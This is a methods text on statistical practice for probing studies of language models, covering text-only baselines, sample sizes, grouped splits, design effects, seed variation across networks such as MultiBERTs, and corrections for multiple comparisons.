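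Marks and Tegmark claimed that language models represent whether a statement is true. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, wording alone predicts truth with 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy, so a high probe score on those datasets is weak evidence for the claim. Their transfer results are much stronger evidence. Probes trained on the number statements scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, while a text classifier trained and tested the same way scored 0.49.

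The last study, by Chen and colleagues, reported that Llama-2-Chat represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Its probes for these attributes scored 0.94 to 0.98, while the text floor is 0.92 to 0.98. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had played the users and written the conversations to reflect the attributes, so the text largely reveals them. The model may still represent its user, but testing for that requires conversations that don't reveal the attributes.

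U helps little for user attributes because the headroom is so small. For education, the probe's accuracy is only about one point below the floor, but U is −0.24.

### How many questions the harder comparison needs

A better baseline usually leaves a smaller difference to detect. To distinguish 60% accuracy from a chance level of 50%, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 153 questions. If the comparison is a text-only baseline of 57%, and the researcher treats that as a fixed number, the same formula gives

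n = [(1.645 × 0.495 + 0.842 × 0.490) / 0.03]² ≈ 1,670

which is about 11 times as many.

But the 57% is also an estimate, since the text classifier takes the same test. The researcher should therefore compare the two classifiers question by question. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right, the required number is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (d − 0.03²) / 0.03²

| Questions on which exactly one is right | Questions needed |
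|---|---|
| 20% | about 1,370 |
| 30% | about 2,050 |
| 49% | about 3,330 |

The two classifiers would disagree on 49% of the questions if their errors were independent (0.60 × 0.43 + 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.49). If they rely on some of the same cues, they will disagree less. If they disagree on 30% of the questions, a study with 158 test questions, which is enough for the comparison with chance, would detect the 3-point advantage only about 17% of the time.

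The number of questions needed depends on how large a difference would matter. If only a 10-point advantage over the text would be interesting, distinguishing 67% from 57% takes about 180 questions at the same rate of disagreement. A probe with 60% accuracy would then usually fail the test, as it should.

### Exploration and uncertain ceilings

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A researcher who scans 32 layers to decide where to look next does not need to compare the results with 100 random networks. The exemption does not cover a statement in an abstract that layer 20 represents correctness, because that is no longer a hypothesis.

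Computing time is rarely a good reason to skip all the comparisons. A text classifier takes minutes to train. Repeating the running example's 480 fits on 100 random networks means 48,000 fits, or about 13 hours at one second each, plus the time to collect the activations.

A stronger objection to U is that a researcher who estimates the ceiling with a weak method will set it too low and make the probe look better than it is. When Garg used linear methods throughout his own experiment, the estimated ceiling was 0.63, and a probe with an R² of 0.60 appeared to recover 95% of the headroom. Against the exact ceiling of 0.82, the same probe recovers only about 73%. A floor that is too low also inflates U.

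In the running example, a probe score of 60% and a floor of 57% give a U of 0.07 if the ceiling is 100%, and 0.38 if the ceiling is 65%. Nobody knows the true ceiling, so it is safer to report the probe's score next to the floor, with an interval for the difference.

### Interventions and non-identifiability

Other critics think that even a good baseline addresses the wrong question. The direct way to test whether a network uses some information is to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how much the information that can be decoded from a network can differ from the information the network uses.

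In one experiment, linear probes were trained to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. Each probe's direction was tested by replacing the component of one person's activations along that direction with another person's. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade of birth should move towards the other person's. For a probe without regularisation, the squared error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. For a strongly regularised probe, the error fell to 7.1.

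A held-out test would have revealed the problem with the unregularised birth-year probe, whose prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new data. The same test would not have worked in a toy transformer, where the unregularised probe predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the regularised one, but changing the activations along the unregularised probe's direction had almost no effect on the output. This evidence comes from one toy network and one language model, and it covers regression probes, not logistic ones. But it shows that a probe can decode a property well from directions that barely affect the network's output.

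A network may use a property even if an intervention on it fails. Llama-2-7B had a usable birth-year direction at the same layer, but the unregularised probe missed it. Many sets of probe weights can predict the labels about equally well, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls underspecification, one source of non-identifiability. The paper recommends restricting the allowed explanations, for instance by regularisation.

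Interventions have a different problem, called overdetermination, when a network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. In the paper's minimal example, the input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit leaves the output correct because the other is enough. A alone, B alone, and both together therefore fit the behaviour perfectly as explanations. More data cannot separate them, and preferring the simplest explanation cannot decide between A and B because they are interchangeable.

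A different intervention can distinguish the candidate explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation that includes only A, which leaves the explanation that includes both. The right interventions are obvious in this toy network, but in a large one, where backup mechanisms may operate only in some contexts, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

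## How many independent observations a probing study has

The sample sizes so far were numbers of independent questions, but probing data usually contain many related measurements. Suppose the test set in the running example has 100 base questions in 10 wordings each, and the researcher runs the probe at 20 tokens of every text with each of five seeds. This gives 100 × 10 × 20 × 5 = 100,000 predictions, all from one network. Researchers disagree about whether the sample size is the number of tokens, texts, base questions, seeds or networks.

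Each of these can be the right number, depending on what the claim generalises to.

| The claim is about | Units that count | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Other token positions in these texts | Tokens | At most 20,000 |
| New wordings of these 100 questions | Texts | 1,000 |
| New questions of the same kind | Base questions | 100 |
| Other probes trained the same way | Training sets and probe seeds | 1 training set, 5 seeds |
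| Other networks trained the same way | Trained networks | 1 |

*Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) retells an example from the 1970s by Herbert Clark, in which two researchers test the same hypothesis with 20 words each and get significant but contradictory results. Both researchers treated their 20 words as if they were the whole language. A probing study makes the same mistake if it tests 100 questions thousands of times and then generalizes to all questions.

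Related measurements can make the probe's score too high, and they can also make the interval around that score too narrow.

### Leaks between related examples

Bogdan demonstrated that tokens from the same response have similar activations. He recorded the layer-10 activations at every token while a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, answered 50 multiple-choice questions. He then pooled the tokens, more than 10,000 in all, split them at random into five folds and trained a logistic regression to predict which response each token came from. Its accuracy was over 90%, compared with 2% by chance. This was so high that he wondered whether he had made an error, but a different kind of classifier still reached 65%.

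Suppose a researcher labels every token by whether the response ends in a correct answer, so all the tokens in a response have the same label. A random split puts some of those tokens in the training set and others in the test set. A probe can then predict a test token's label by identifying which response the token came from. If it does this for 90% of test tokens and is right on half of the rest, it scores 95%, even if the activations carry no information about correctness.

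A correctness probe draws only one boundary, while Bogdan's classifier had 50 classes, but this hardly limits the leak when there are so few responses. The model's activations have 1,536 dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to divide 50 typical points into any two groups. It could not do this with tens of thousands of responses, so the danger is greatest when a study has many tokens from few texts.

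The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps related examples together:

1. Give every example the identifier of its group, here the base question.
2. Divide the identifiers, not the examples, between training, validation and test sets.
3. Fit everything that learns from data, including any rescaling of the activations, on the training groups only.
4. Check that no identifier appears in two sets.

The groups used to split the data should match the claim. A split by base question tests whether the probe works on new questions, but a claim about new topics needs a split by topic. Grouping doesn't make the training set less repetitive, so a probe may still waste capacity on fitting the peculiarities of individual responses. Bogdan handled this problem by keeping only one data point per response.

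Grouping folds by question does not always change a probe's accuracy much. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. They trained probes to tell whether the model had ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. Each question could supply up to 15 continuations. Switching from random folds to folds grouped by base question changed accuracy by less than 2 points on every task, and they concluded that the probes were not just recognising questions.

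Two features of the study probably kept the leak small. The same question could lead to different behaviour depending on which step the researchers altered, so the question alone did not determine the label. They had also compressed the activations from 10,752 dimensions to 128, which reduces how much a linear probe can memorise. But 2 points is still not negligible, because the best probe for all three behaviours beat always guessing the most common class by only 8.1 points.

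A researcher can measure the leakage in their own data by comparing the scores from both kinds of split. If the scores agree, random splitting had little effect on the estimate, but the sample size is still not the number of texts.

### The design effect

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on k base questions, each in m wordings. The result for each wording is 1 if the probe is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let σ² be the variance of these results, and let ρ be the correlation between the results for two wordings of the same question. Assume that results for different questions are independent.

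The average over the m wordings of one question has variance

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term in the bracket on the left comes from the m individual results, and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of wordings. Averaging over k independent questions divides this by k:

Var(accuracy) = σ²/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With km independent texts, the variance would be σ²/(km). The design effect, which is how much the relatedness of observations multiplies the required sample size, is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

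For 10 paraphrases per question and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from chance takes 153 independent questions, so with paraphrases it takes 153 × 3.7 ≈ 566 texts, or 57 base questions with 10 paraphrases each. Paraphrasing therefore reduces the number of base questions needed from 153 to 57, but the benefit of adding more paraphrases shrinks quickly.

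| Wordings per question | Design effect | Independent observations per question | Base questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 153 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 68 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 57 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 3.3 | 47 |

A question contributes at most 1/ρ independent observations, here 3.3, no matter how many wordings the researcher writes. Counting tokens as observations can overstate the sample size even more. With 200 tokens per question and a correlation of 0.5, the 20,000 tokens in the example would be equivalent to about 199 independent observations.

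Ignoring the design effect raises the false positive rate. A probe that has learned nothing tends to give similar predictions for ten wordings of a question, and the model usually answers them alike, so the probe is often right or wrong on nearly all of them. If the probe's correctness has a correlation of 0.3 across wordings of the same question, and the researcher counts the 1,000 texts as independent, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 20% of the time.

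The same 1,000 results have different standard errors for different claims. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 3.0 points for a claim about new questions and 1.3 points for a claim about new wordings of the same 100 questions. The second is smaller because the questions are fixed, so differences between them add no sampling error. The usual formula for independent texts gives 1.5 points, which is wrong for both claims. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues, who say that correlation within groups does not by itself determine whether to adjust for the groups, because the choice depends on how the researcher drew the sample.

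### Estimating the correlation, and bootstrapping by question

The researcher can estimate ρ from a small pilot. They score the probe on each base question separately and take the variance of those question-level scores. If p is the overall accuracy, then

design effect ≈ m × (variance of question-level scores) / [p(1 − p)]

Suppose the pilot has 40 questions in 10 wordings each, an accuracy of 60% and a variance of 0.089 between questions. The design effect is then 10 × 0.089 / 0.24 ≈ 3.7, and ρ = (3.7 − 1)/9 = 0.3.

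A pilot of that size gives only a rough estimate of ρ. The standard large-sample formula, which is only approximate for right-or-wrong data, gives a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.42. The required number of texts could then be between about 400 and 730, and planning for the upper end is safer.

The number of independent observations depends on the correlation between the probe's results on paraphrases, not on the correlation between the activations. When two probes are compared, it depends on the correlation between the differences in their results, which may be smaller because both probes tend to fail on the same hard questions. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, computes clustered standard errors, but the ρ in its power simulation measures how far the same items are difficult for both models. Entering the correlation between paraphrases as ρ would therefore give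 a meaningless sample size.

Once the data are in, no formula for ρ is necessary. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the observed similarity within each group. He describes them as a sliding scale that runs from treating every text as independent to treating each group as a single observation. A cluster bootstrap does much the same by resampling, and it also works for the AUROC:

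1. Draw 100 base questions at random from the 100 in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten wordings of each question drawn.
3. Calculate the score on this new set.
4. Repeat, say, 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two probes, the researcher scores both on the same draws. Permutation tests need a similar adjustment. If the researcher shuffles labels among individual texts, different wordings of a question no longer share a label, and the shuffled scores vary too little. Shuffling labels between questions, with each question's ten labels kept together, avoids this.

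All these methods need a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as a customary minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that clustered standard errors fail on small datasets, and recommends a Bayesian multilevel model similar to the one behind partial pooling. The running example, with 100 base questions, probably has enough groups, but a study with 1,000 responses to five prompts does not.

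### Why folds are not replicates

Many probing studies report the average accuracy over five cross-validation folds and calculate its standard error as if the five scores came from separate experiments. But any two of the training sets share three-quarters of their examples, and each test fold is part of the training data for the other four probes.

In 2004, Bengio and Grandvalet worked out what this does to the variance. As *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) explains, their result has three ingredients: the variance σ² of a single error, the covariance ω between errors in the same fold, and the covariance γ between errors in different folds. With n examples and f of them in each fold,

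Var(cross-validated score) = [σ² + (f − 1)ω + (n − f)γ] / n

The usual variance estimate, calculated from the spread of fold scores, assumes that the covariance γ is zero. When γ is positive, the estimate is too low by exactly γ on average. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) attributes γ to training examples that probes share and to examples that are used for testing in one fold and training in another.

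Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimate based on a single cross-validation run is unbiased for every kind of data, so the researcher cannot simply estimate γ and add it back. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) instead repeats the whole procedure independently with new seeds, though the precision then depends on the number of repetitions. If every repetition uses the same questions, this measures only the variation from how the questions are split, not the variation from which questions the researcher collected.

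Varoquaux (2017) estimated how large the resulting errors can be in neuroimaging. In *Cross-validation failure*, he simulated a simple classification task with a true accuracy of about 75%, cross-validated a linear classifier on small samples, and then measured its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He combined the results with errors observed on brain data to estimate the bounds within which 90% of cross-validated scores should fall.

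| Sample size | Error in measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

The median sample size in 642 neuroimaging studies was 89. Tossing a biased coin 100 times would give an error of only about ±7 points, so random variation in the test set is just part of the problem. The trained classifier also varies with its training data, and brain measurements are often correlated. In the simulations, bounds based on the standard error across folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulation to the AUROC for a study of drug-activity prediction and also found that the error bars were often too narrow.

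Varoquaux then took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He ran almost 50 standard analyses. Their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% when he used all 12 sessions, but one analysis reached 71% when he used only four.

Probing studies, much like neuroscience studies, have few cases and many dimensions, although a researcher who can generate 1,000 independent questions is better off than most neuroscientists. The researcher can also avoid the problem with cross-validation folds by training one probe and testing it on separate questions. A confidence interval that accounts for groups of related questions is then correct, but only for that probe.

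### Three kinds of seed

A paper that reports "five seeds" may mean any of three things, and they support different claims.

- A split seed decides which questions go into the training and test sets. Averaging over many splits removes the luck of one division, but adds no questions.
- A probe-training seed is the kind used in the running example. Averaging over these seeds removes randomness in the fitting.
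- A network-training seed sets the starting weights of the network itself and the order of its training data. A new value requires training another network.

In the running example, the five seeds may add no independent observations. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so all five seeds lead to the same probe if training runs to completion. Their identical scores show that the fitting worked, but are no evidence that the finding is stable. Probes that are small neural networks vary between seeds, but that variation doesn't measure how the result would differ in other language models.

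For a claim about networks trained in a certain way, the researcher needs several of them. Suppose S networks take the same test of n independent questions. The score of a typical network varies with its training seed, with variance σ_seed², and the average difficulty of the test varies with the choice of questions, with variance σ_item² per question. The variance of the overall average is then

Var(mean) = σ_seed²/S + σ_item²/n

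plus a smaller term for questions that suit some networks better than others, which shrinks with S × n. More questions reduce only the part that is divided by n. If the standard deviation between networks is 2 points and the researcher has five of them, the standard error can never fall below 2/√5 ≈ 0.9 points, even with unlimited text.

The table gives the standard error in points at an accuracy of 60%, if all the variation between questions is common to the networks.

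| Networks | 158 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions | Unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Adding networks barely reduces the uncertainty when there are 158 questions, but with 10,000 questions it is the only way to reduce it. The researcher also has to estimate the variation between networks, which is impossible with one network and imprecise with five. With five networks and unlimited questions, allowing for this imprecision widens the 95% interval from about ±1.8 to ±2.5 points.

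### MultiBERTs and claims about other networks

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made this problem practical to study in language research by training BERT 25 times and releasing all 25 networks in *The MultiBERTs*. The runs differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. The paper distinguishes claims about an artifact, meaning one particular trained network, from claims about the procedure that produced it.

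"The MultiBERTs" introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which extends the bootstrap to networks. Each round draws networks and test examples separately, both with replacement, and averages the scores of the drawn networks on the drawn examples. If each network has several probe seeds, the researcher averages over them within the network so that they don't count as extra networks. When two methods start from the same networks, both use the same draws.

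Their main example is close to a probing study. They trained a small classifier on BERT's fixed activations to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and measured bias as the correlation between its errors and the gender balance of 60 occupations. Accuracy was steady across networks, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points. But the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with only one network could have reported almost no bias or a great deal of it.

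Most of the variation in scores came from differences between the networks. Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers per network, and the networks' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they averaged random sets of five classifiers, ignoring which network each belonged to, the standard deviation was only 0.05. The variance between networks was therefore nearly five times what it would have been if the networks were interchangeable.

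To reduce the bias, they then swapped the gendered pronouns in the training text and compared further training of existing networks on this text with training new ones on it from the start. Training from the start gave a bias score about 0.06 lower, but the p-value depended on what they resampled.

| Resampled | Claim it fits | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Networks only | New networks, these 60 occupations | 0.005 |
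| Occupations only | These networks, new occupations | 0.053 |
| Both | New networks and new occupations | 0.132 |

All three p-values come from the same experiment. The smallest would support a confident headline, but only about the 60 occupations in the test.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines which parts of a finding carry over to other networks, using nine training seeds of each of four small Pythia models, 36 networks in all. Trott looked for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that attend mostly to the previous token. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four model sizes. Models of the same size followed very similar paths across seeds, but the position of the heads varied considerably more.

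For probing, this suggests that the claim "networks of this kind represent correctness" may generalise better than "layer 20 represents correctness", although Trott measured attention rather than decodable information. His largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the evidence may not apply to current large models.

Generalizing from seeds of one architecture to language models in general is harder. Benito-Santos and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models, which are regressions that give each network and each architecture its own random offset. In their case study, six single-language networks from three architectures produced 36 scores across tasks and scoring modes. The offsets keep the analysis from treating these scores as if they came from 36 independent networks, while separate tests for each condition would have had very little power. Even with this method, three architectures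 give only a rough idea of how much architectures differ, and these three were popular choices, not a random sample of language models.

### Evidence that would settle the unit

The claim determines which units the researcher has to count, and measurements show how much the choice matters. If the choice is between texts and base questions, a pilot with several wordings per question can settle it. A correlation near zero between results for wordings of the same question means that each text adds almost as much information as an independent question, while a correlation near one means that the extra wordings add almost none. Researchers can also check whether a result holds when they count base questions instead. Jia and Mu ran a regression on 28,584 continuations, then repeated the analysis with one aggregated result for each of 7,104 base questions, and the main pattern held.

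Researchers need several networks that differ only in their training seed to test whether a result from one network holds for others. Each MultiBERTs run took about 1,728 hours of processor time on specialised chips. For many questions, a researcher can run the probe on the released MultiBERTs or Pythia seeds instead of training new networks, and measure how much its accuracy varies. If the accuracy barely varies, it is more plausible that a result from a single larger network would hold for other seeds, but that network is still only one observation.

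Counting positive results, as Bogdan did with his 20 responses, also works for a few networks if each has its own test questions. If none of the networks carries the information, five networks will all score above chance about 3% of the time, and four will about 6% of the time, so a one-sided 5% test based only on direction needs at least five networks. A researcher with one network can still make a precise claim about that network.

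## Which tests to correct together, and by which method

The running example has 480 fitted probes, but the number of tests to correct for depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

Suppose the claim is "some layer encodes whether the coming answer will be correct", and it is tested on 32 layers with three extraction methods. A positive result from any of the 96 combinations would support it. If none of them carries any information, testing at the 5% level would produce 96 × 0.05 = 4.8 false positives on average, and independent tests would produce at least one about 99% of the time. These 96 tests form one family, a set of tests whose false positives the researcher controls together because they serve the same claim.

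### "Any" claims, "all" claims and the cases between

The claim "layer 20 encodes correctness under every extraction method" needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the researcher chose layer 20 in advance and will make the claim only if all three methods pass at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one method recovers nothing, and the researcher will wrongly make it only if that method passes by chance, which has a probability of at most 5%.

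Requiring all three tests to pass reduces power. With 153 independent questions, each test has an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy of 60%. If the three results were independent, all three would pass only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time, and restoring 80% power would take about 237 questions. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the three probes are tested on the same questions and tend to succeed or fail together.

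Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set up an "all" claim of this kind. They asked whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations is also the best direction for changing the model's behaviour. They found that the two differ in a particular way, and would call this finding universal only if it held in all three models. They also fixed one layer per model in advance, at about 44% of its depth, so they had no choice of layer to correct for. Their criterion compares curves rather than p-values, but the logic is the same. A later sweep over ten depths gave the same answer in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The one exception would contradict a claim about every layer, but the sweep is still good evidence that the result does not depend on the layer they chose.

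Some claims combine the two forms, and the wording then matters:

- "At some layer, all three methods work." For each layer, the researcher takes the largest of the three p-values, then corrects for 32 layers.
- "With each method, some layer works." The researcher corrects for 32 layers within each method, then requires all three methods to pass at 5%.

The second claim is weaker, because the successful layer could be layer 8 with one method and layer 25 with another.

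A researcher may also want to claim that a result holds for at least u of n tests. Statisticians call this a partial conjunction, and *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) covers several ways to test it. The simplest multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by n − u + 1. If the three extraction methods give p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.30, the combined p-value is 3 × 0.001 = 0.003 for "at least one method works", 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 for "at least two work", and 0.30 for "all three work".

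A list of separate claims is harder to handle. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that only "any" claims need a stricter threshold, and that a researcher who draws a separate conclusion from each test can use the ordinary one, even with many tests on the same data. That is right for a layer chosen in advance. But suppose the researcher tests all 96 combinations, finds that layer 20 passes, and writes that layer 20 encodes correctness. If layer 12 had passed instead, the researcher would have written the same sentence about layer 12, so this is effectively an "any" claim and needs the correction for all 96 tests.

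The five seeds for one layer and method don't add to the number of tests, because they repeat the same measurement. The researcher averages their scores and tests the average once. Treating each seed as a separate hypothesis would inflate the family to 480 tests, and accepting a combination because one of its seeds passed would give it more chances to pass by luck. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) describes this rule, in which each seed contributes one observation at each tested point and the correction covers the layers. The paper departs from the rule in one analysis, where it pools raw counts over all seeds and so treats every count as an independent observation.

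### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose the researcher tests eight layers for an "any" claim and gets these p-values, in ascending order:

0.001, 0.0065, 0.012, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.20, 0.60

Without correction, six are below 0.05. The three most common corrections accept one, two and five of them.

Bonferroni's method divides the threshold by the number of tests m, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Only the p-value of 0.001 passes. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and eight probabilities of 0.00625 add up to 0.05. The method therefore keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the family, at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

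Holm's method relaxes the threshold as it goes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that misses its limit. Everything before it is significant.

Here 0.001 is below its limit of 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and 0.0065 is below its limit of 0.05/7 ≈ 0.0071. The next value, 0.012, is above its limit of 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083, so the procedure stops with two significant results.

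To see why this is safe, suppose m₀ of the eight layers carry no information. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has passed at most m − m₀ other layers, so its limit is at most α/m₀. The chance that at least one of these m₀ p-values falls below α/m₀ is at most α, by the same sum as before. Holm's method therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's, under any dependence between the tests, and never finds fewer results. There is little reason to use plain Bonferroni on a finished set of p-values, though its fixed threshold is convenient for planning.

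The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the limit iα/m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
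|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.0065 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The highest rank within its limit is the fifth, so five results are significant. The limits are based on the estimated share of false positives among the results that pass a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.024 would let through at most 8 × 0.024 ≈ 0.19 false positives on average. Five results pass it, so the estimated share is 0.19/5, or about 4%. Six results would pass a cut-off of 0.041, but the estimated share would be 5.5%, which is too high.

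Benjamini-Hochberg accepts every result up to the highest rank whose p-value meets its limit, so it can accept a result that misses its own limit. If the smallest p-value had been 0.0064 instead of 0.001, Bonferroni and Holm would have accepted nothing, while Benjamini-Hochberg would still have accepted five results.

Its guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively dependent. Probes at different layers that are scored on the same test questions probably meet this condition, since a lucky sample of questions tends to raise all their scores together. Comparisons between layers may violate it. If the researcher tests whether layer 20 beats layer 19 and whether layer 21 beats layer 20, a lucky score at layer 20 helps the first comparison and hurts the second. A stricter version, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, works under any dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m,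 which is about 2.7 for eight tests, and here it would count only the smallest p-value as significant.

### The maximum-statistic test

Bonferroni and Holm control the false positive rate however the tests depend on one another, so they are too strict when the tests largely repeat one another. If all 96 combinations always gave identical scores, there would be only one test, and dividing the threshold by 96 would lower the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.05%. Neighbouring layers usually have similar, though not identical, scores. The permutation test on the highest score measures how much the tests overlap and corrects only as much as that overlap requires. It can also single out one specification in a multiverse analysis.

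The method comes from the statisticians Westfall and Young. Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, explained its use for brain scans, where each of many thousands of locations gets its own test. In the running example it works like this:

1. Calculate the accuracy of each of the 96 combinations on the real labels, averaged over seeds.
2. Shuffle the labels once.
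3. Train and score all 96 combinations again on this one set of shuffled labels.
4. Write down the highest of the 96 accuracies and discard the rest.
5. Repeat the shuffling and scoring until there are, say, 999 maxima.
6. For each real accuracy, count the maxima that reach it. Its corrected p-value is (count + 1)/1,000.

If layer 20 scores 62% with one method and 12 of the 999 maxima are at least that high, its corrected p-value is 13/1,000 = 0.013. This needs no further correction for the 96 tests, because each maximum is the highest of the 96 scores from one shuffled run.

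All combinations must get the same shuffled labels, as with a specification curve. Shuffling separately for each layer would make the 96 scores nearly independent, which would raise the maxima and lose the power the test was meant to preserve.

The maximum is also the only score that gives the right guarantee, because if there is any false positive in the family, the highest score among the uninformative combinations must exceed the threshold. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that in brain scans, if the threshold were based on a lower-ranking score, another location could still score higher.

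In practice, the scores need to be on comparable scales. If one extraction method gave far noisier scores than the others, most of the maxima would come from it, and its noise would set the threshold for all of them. Dividing each score's distance from chance by its standard deviation over the shuffles fixes this.

*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, as the number of tests grows, no other method that applies one common threshold can control the family-wise error rate with more power. The proof assumes that the tests depend on each other in blocks and that few of the effects are real. A network's layers do roughly form blocks of similar layers, but real effects may not be rare, since many layers often carry the same information. In that case, it helps to use a stepwise version, which removes the combinations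 that have passed and recalculates the maxima from the rest, just as Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each success.

### Shuffling data that come in groups

Paraphrased questions require shuffling each base question's labels as a block, but this is not always possible. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, probed three models for whether a piece of evidence supports a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or addresses a different question. Their training set had 144 prompts from 18 scenarios, and prompts from one scenario could have different labels. For each shuffle, they drew one random relabelling per scenario and applied it to all of that scenario's prompts. Every "supports" in a scenario might become "challenges", for example, so prompts that had shared a label still did. They refitted the probe on shuffled labels 1,000 times and scored it each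 time on the same untouched test set. Where they had used the training data to choose the regularisation strength, they chose it again for every shuffle.

The rule for shuffling scores can greatly change a p-value. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether four measures of a model's internal representations correlate with how well its abilities transfer between languages. It used 21 models, many of them from the same few families. For a measure called ANC, the correlation with transfer was 0.84, and shuffling freely across all 21 models gave a p-value of 0.0001. When scores were shuffled only within each family, the p-value rose to 0.405, so most of that correlation could reflect differences between families. Another measure, ILO, still had a p-value of 0.014 under the restricted shuffle. Both shuffles are valid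 tests of different hypotheses, but only the restricted one supports a claim about models of the same family.

### How many shuffles

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), however strong the effect. A Bonferroni correction over 96 tests sets the threshold at 0.05/96 = 1/1,920, so the researcher needs at least 1,919 shuffles. With exactly 1,919, a combination passes only if every shuffled score is below its real score. Even if the 96 combinations share the same shuffles, each one must be refit on every shuffle, which takes about 184,000 fits, or 51 hours at one second each. For the maximum-statistic test, the threshold stays at 0.05, and 999 shuffles take about 27 hours.

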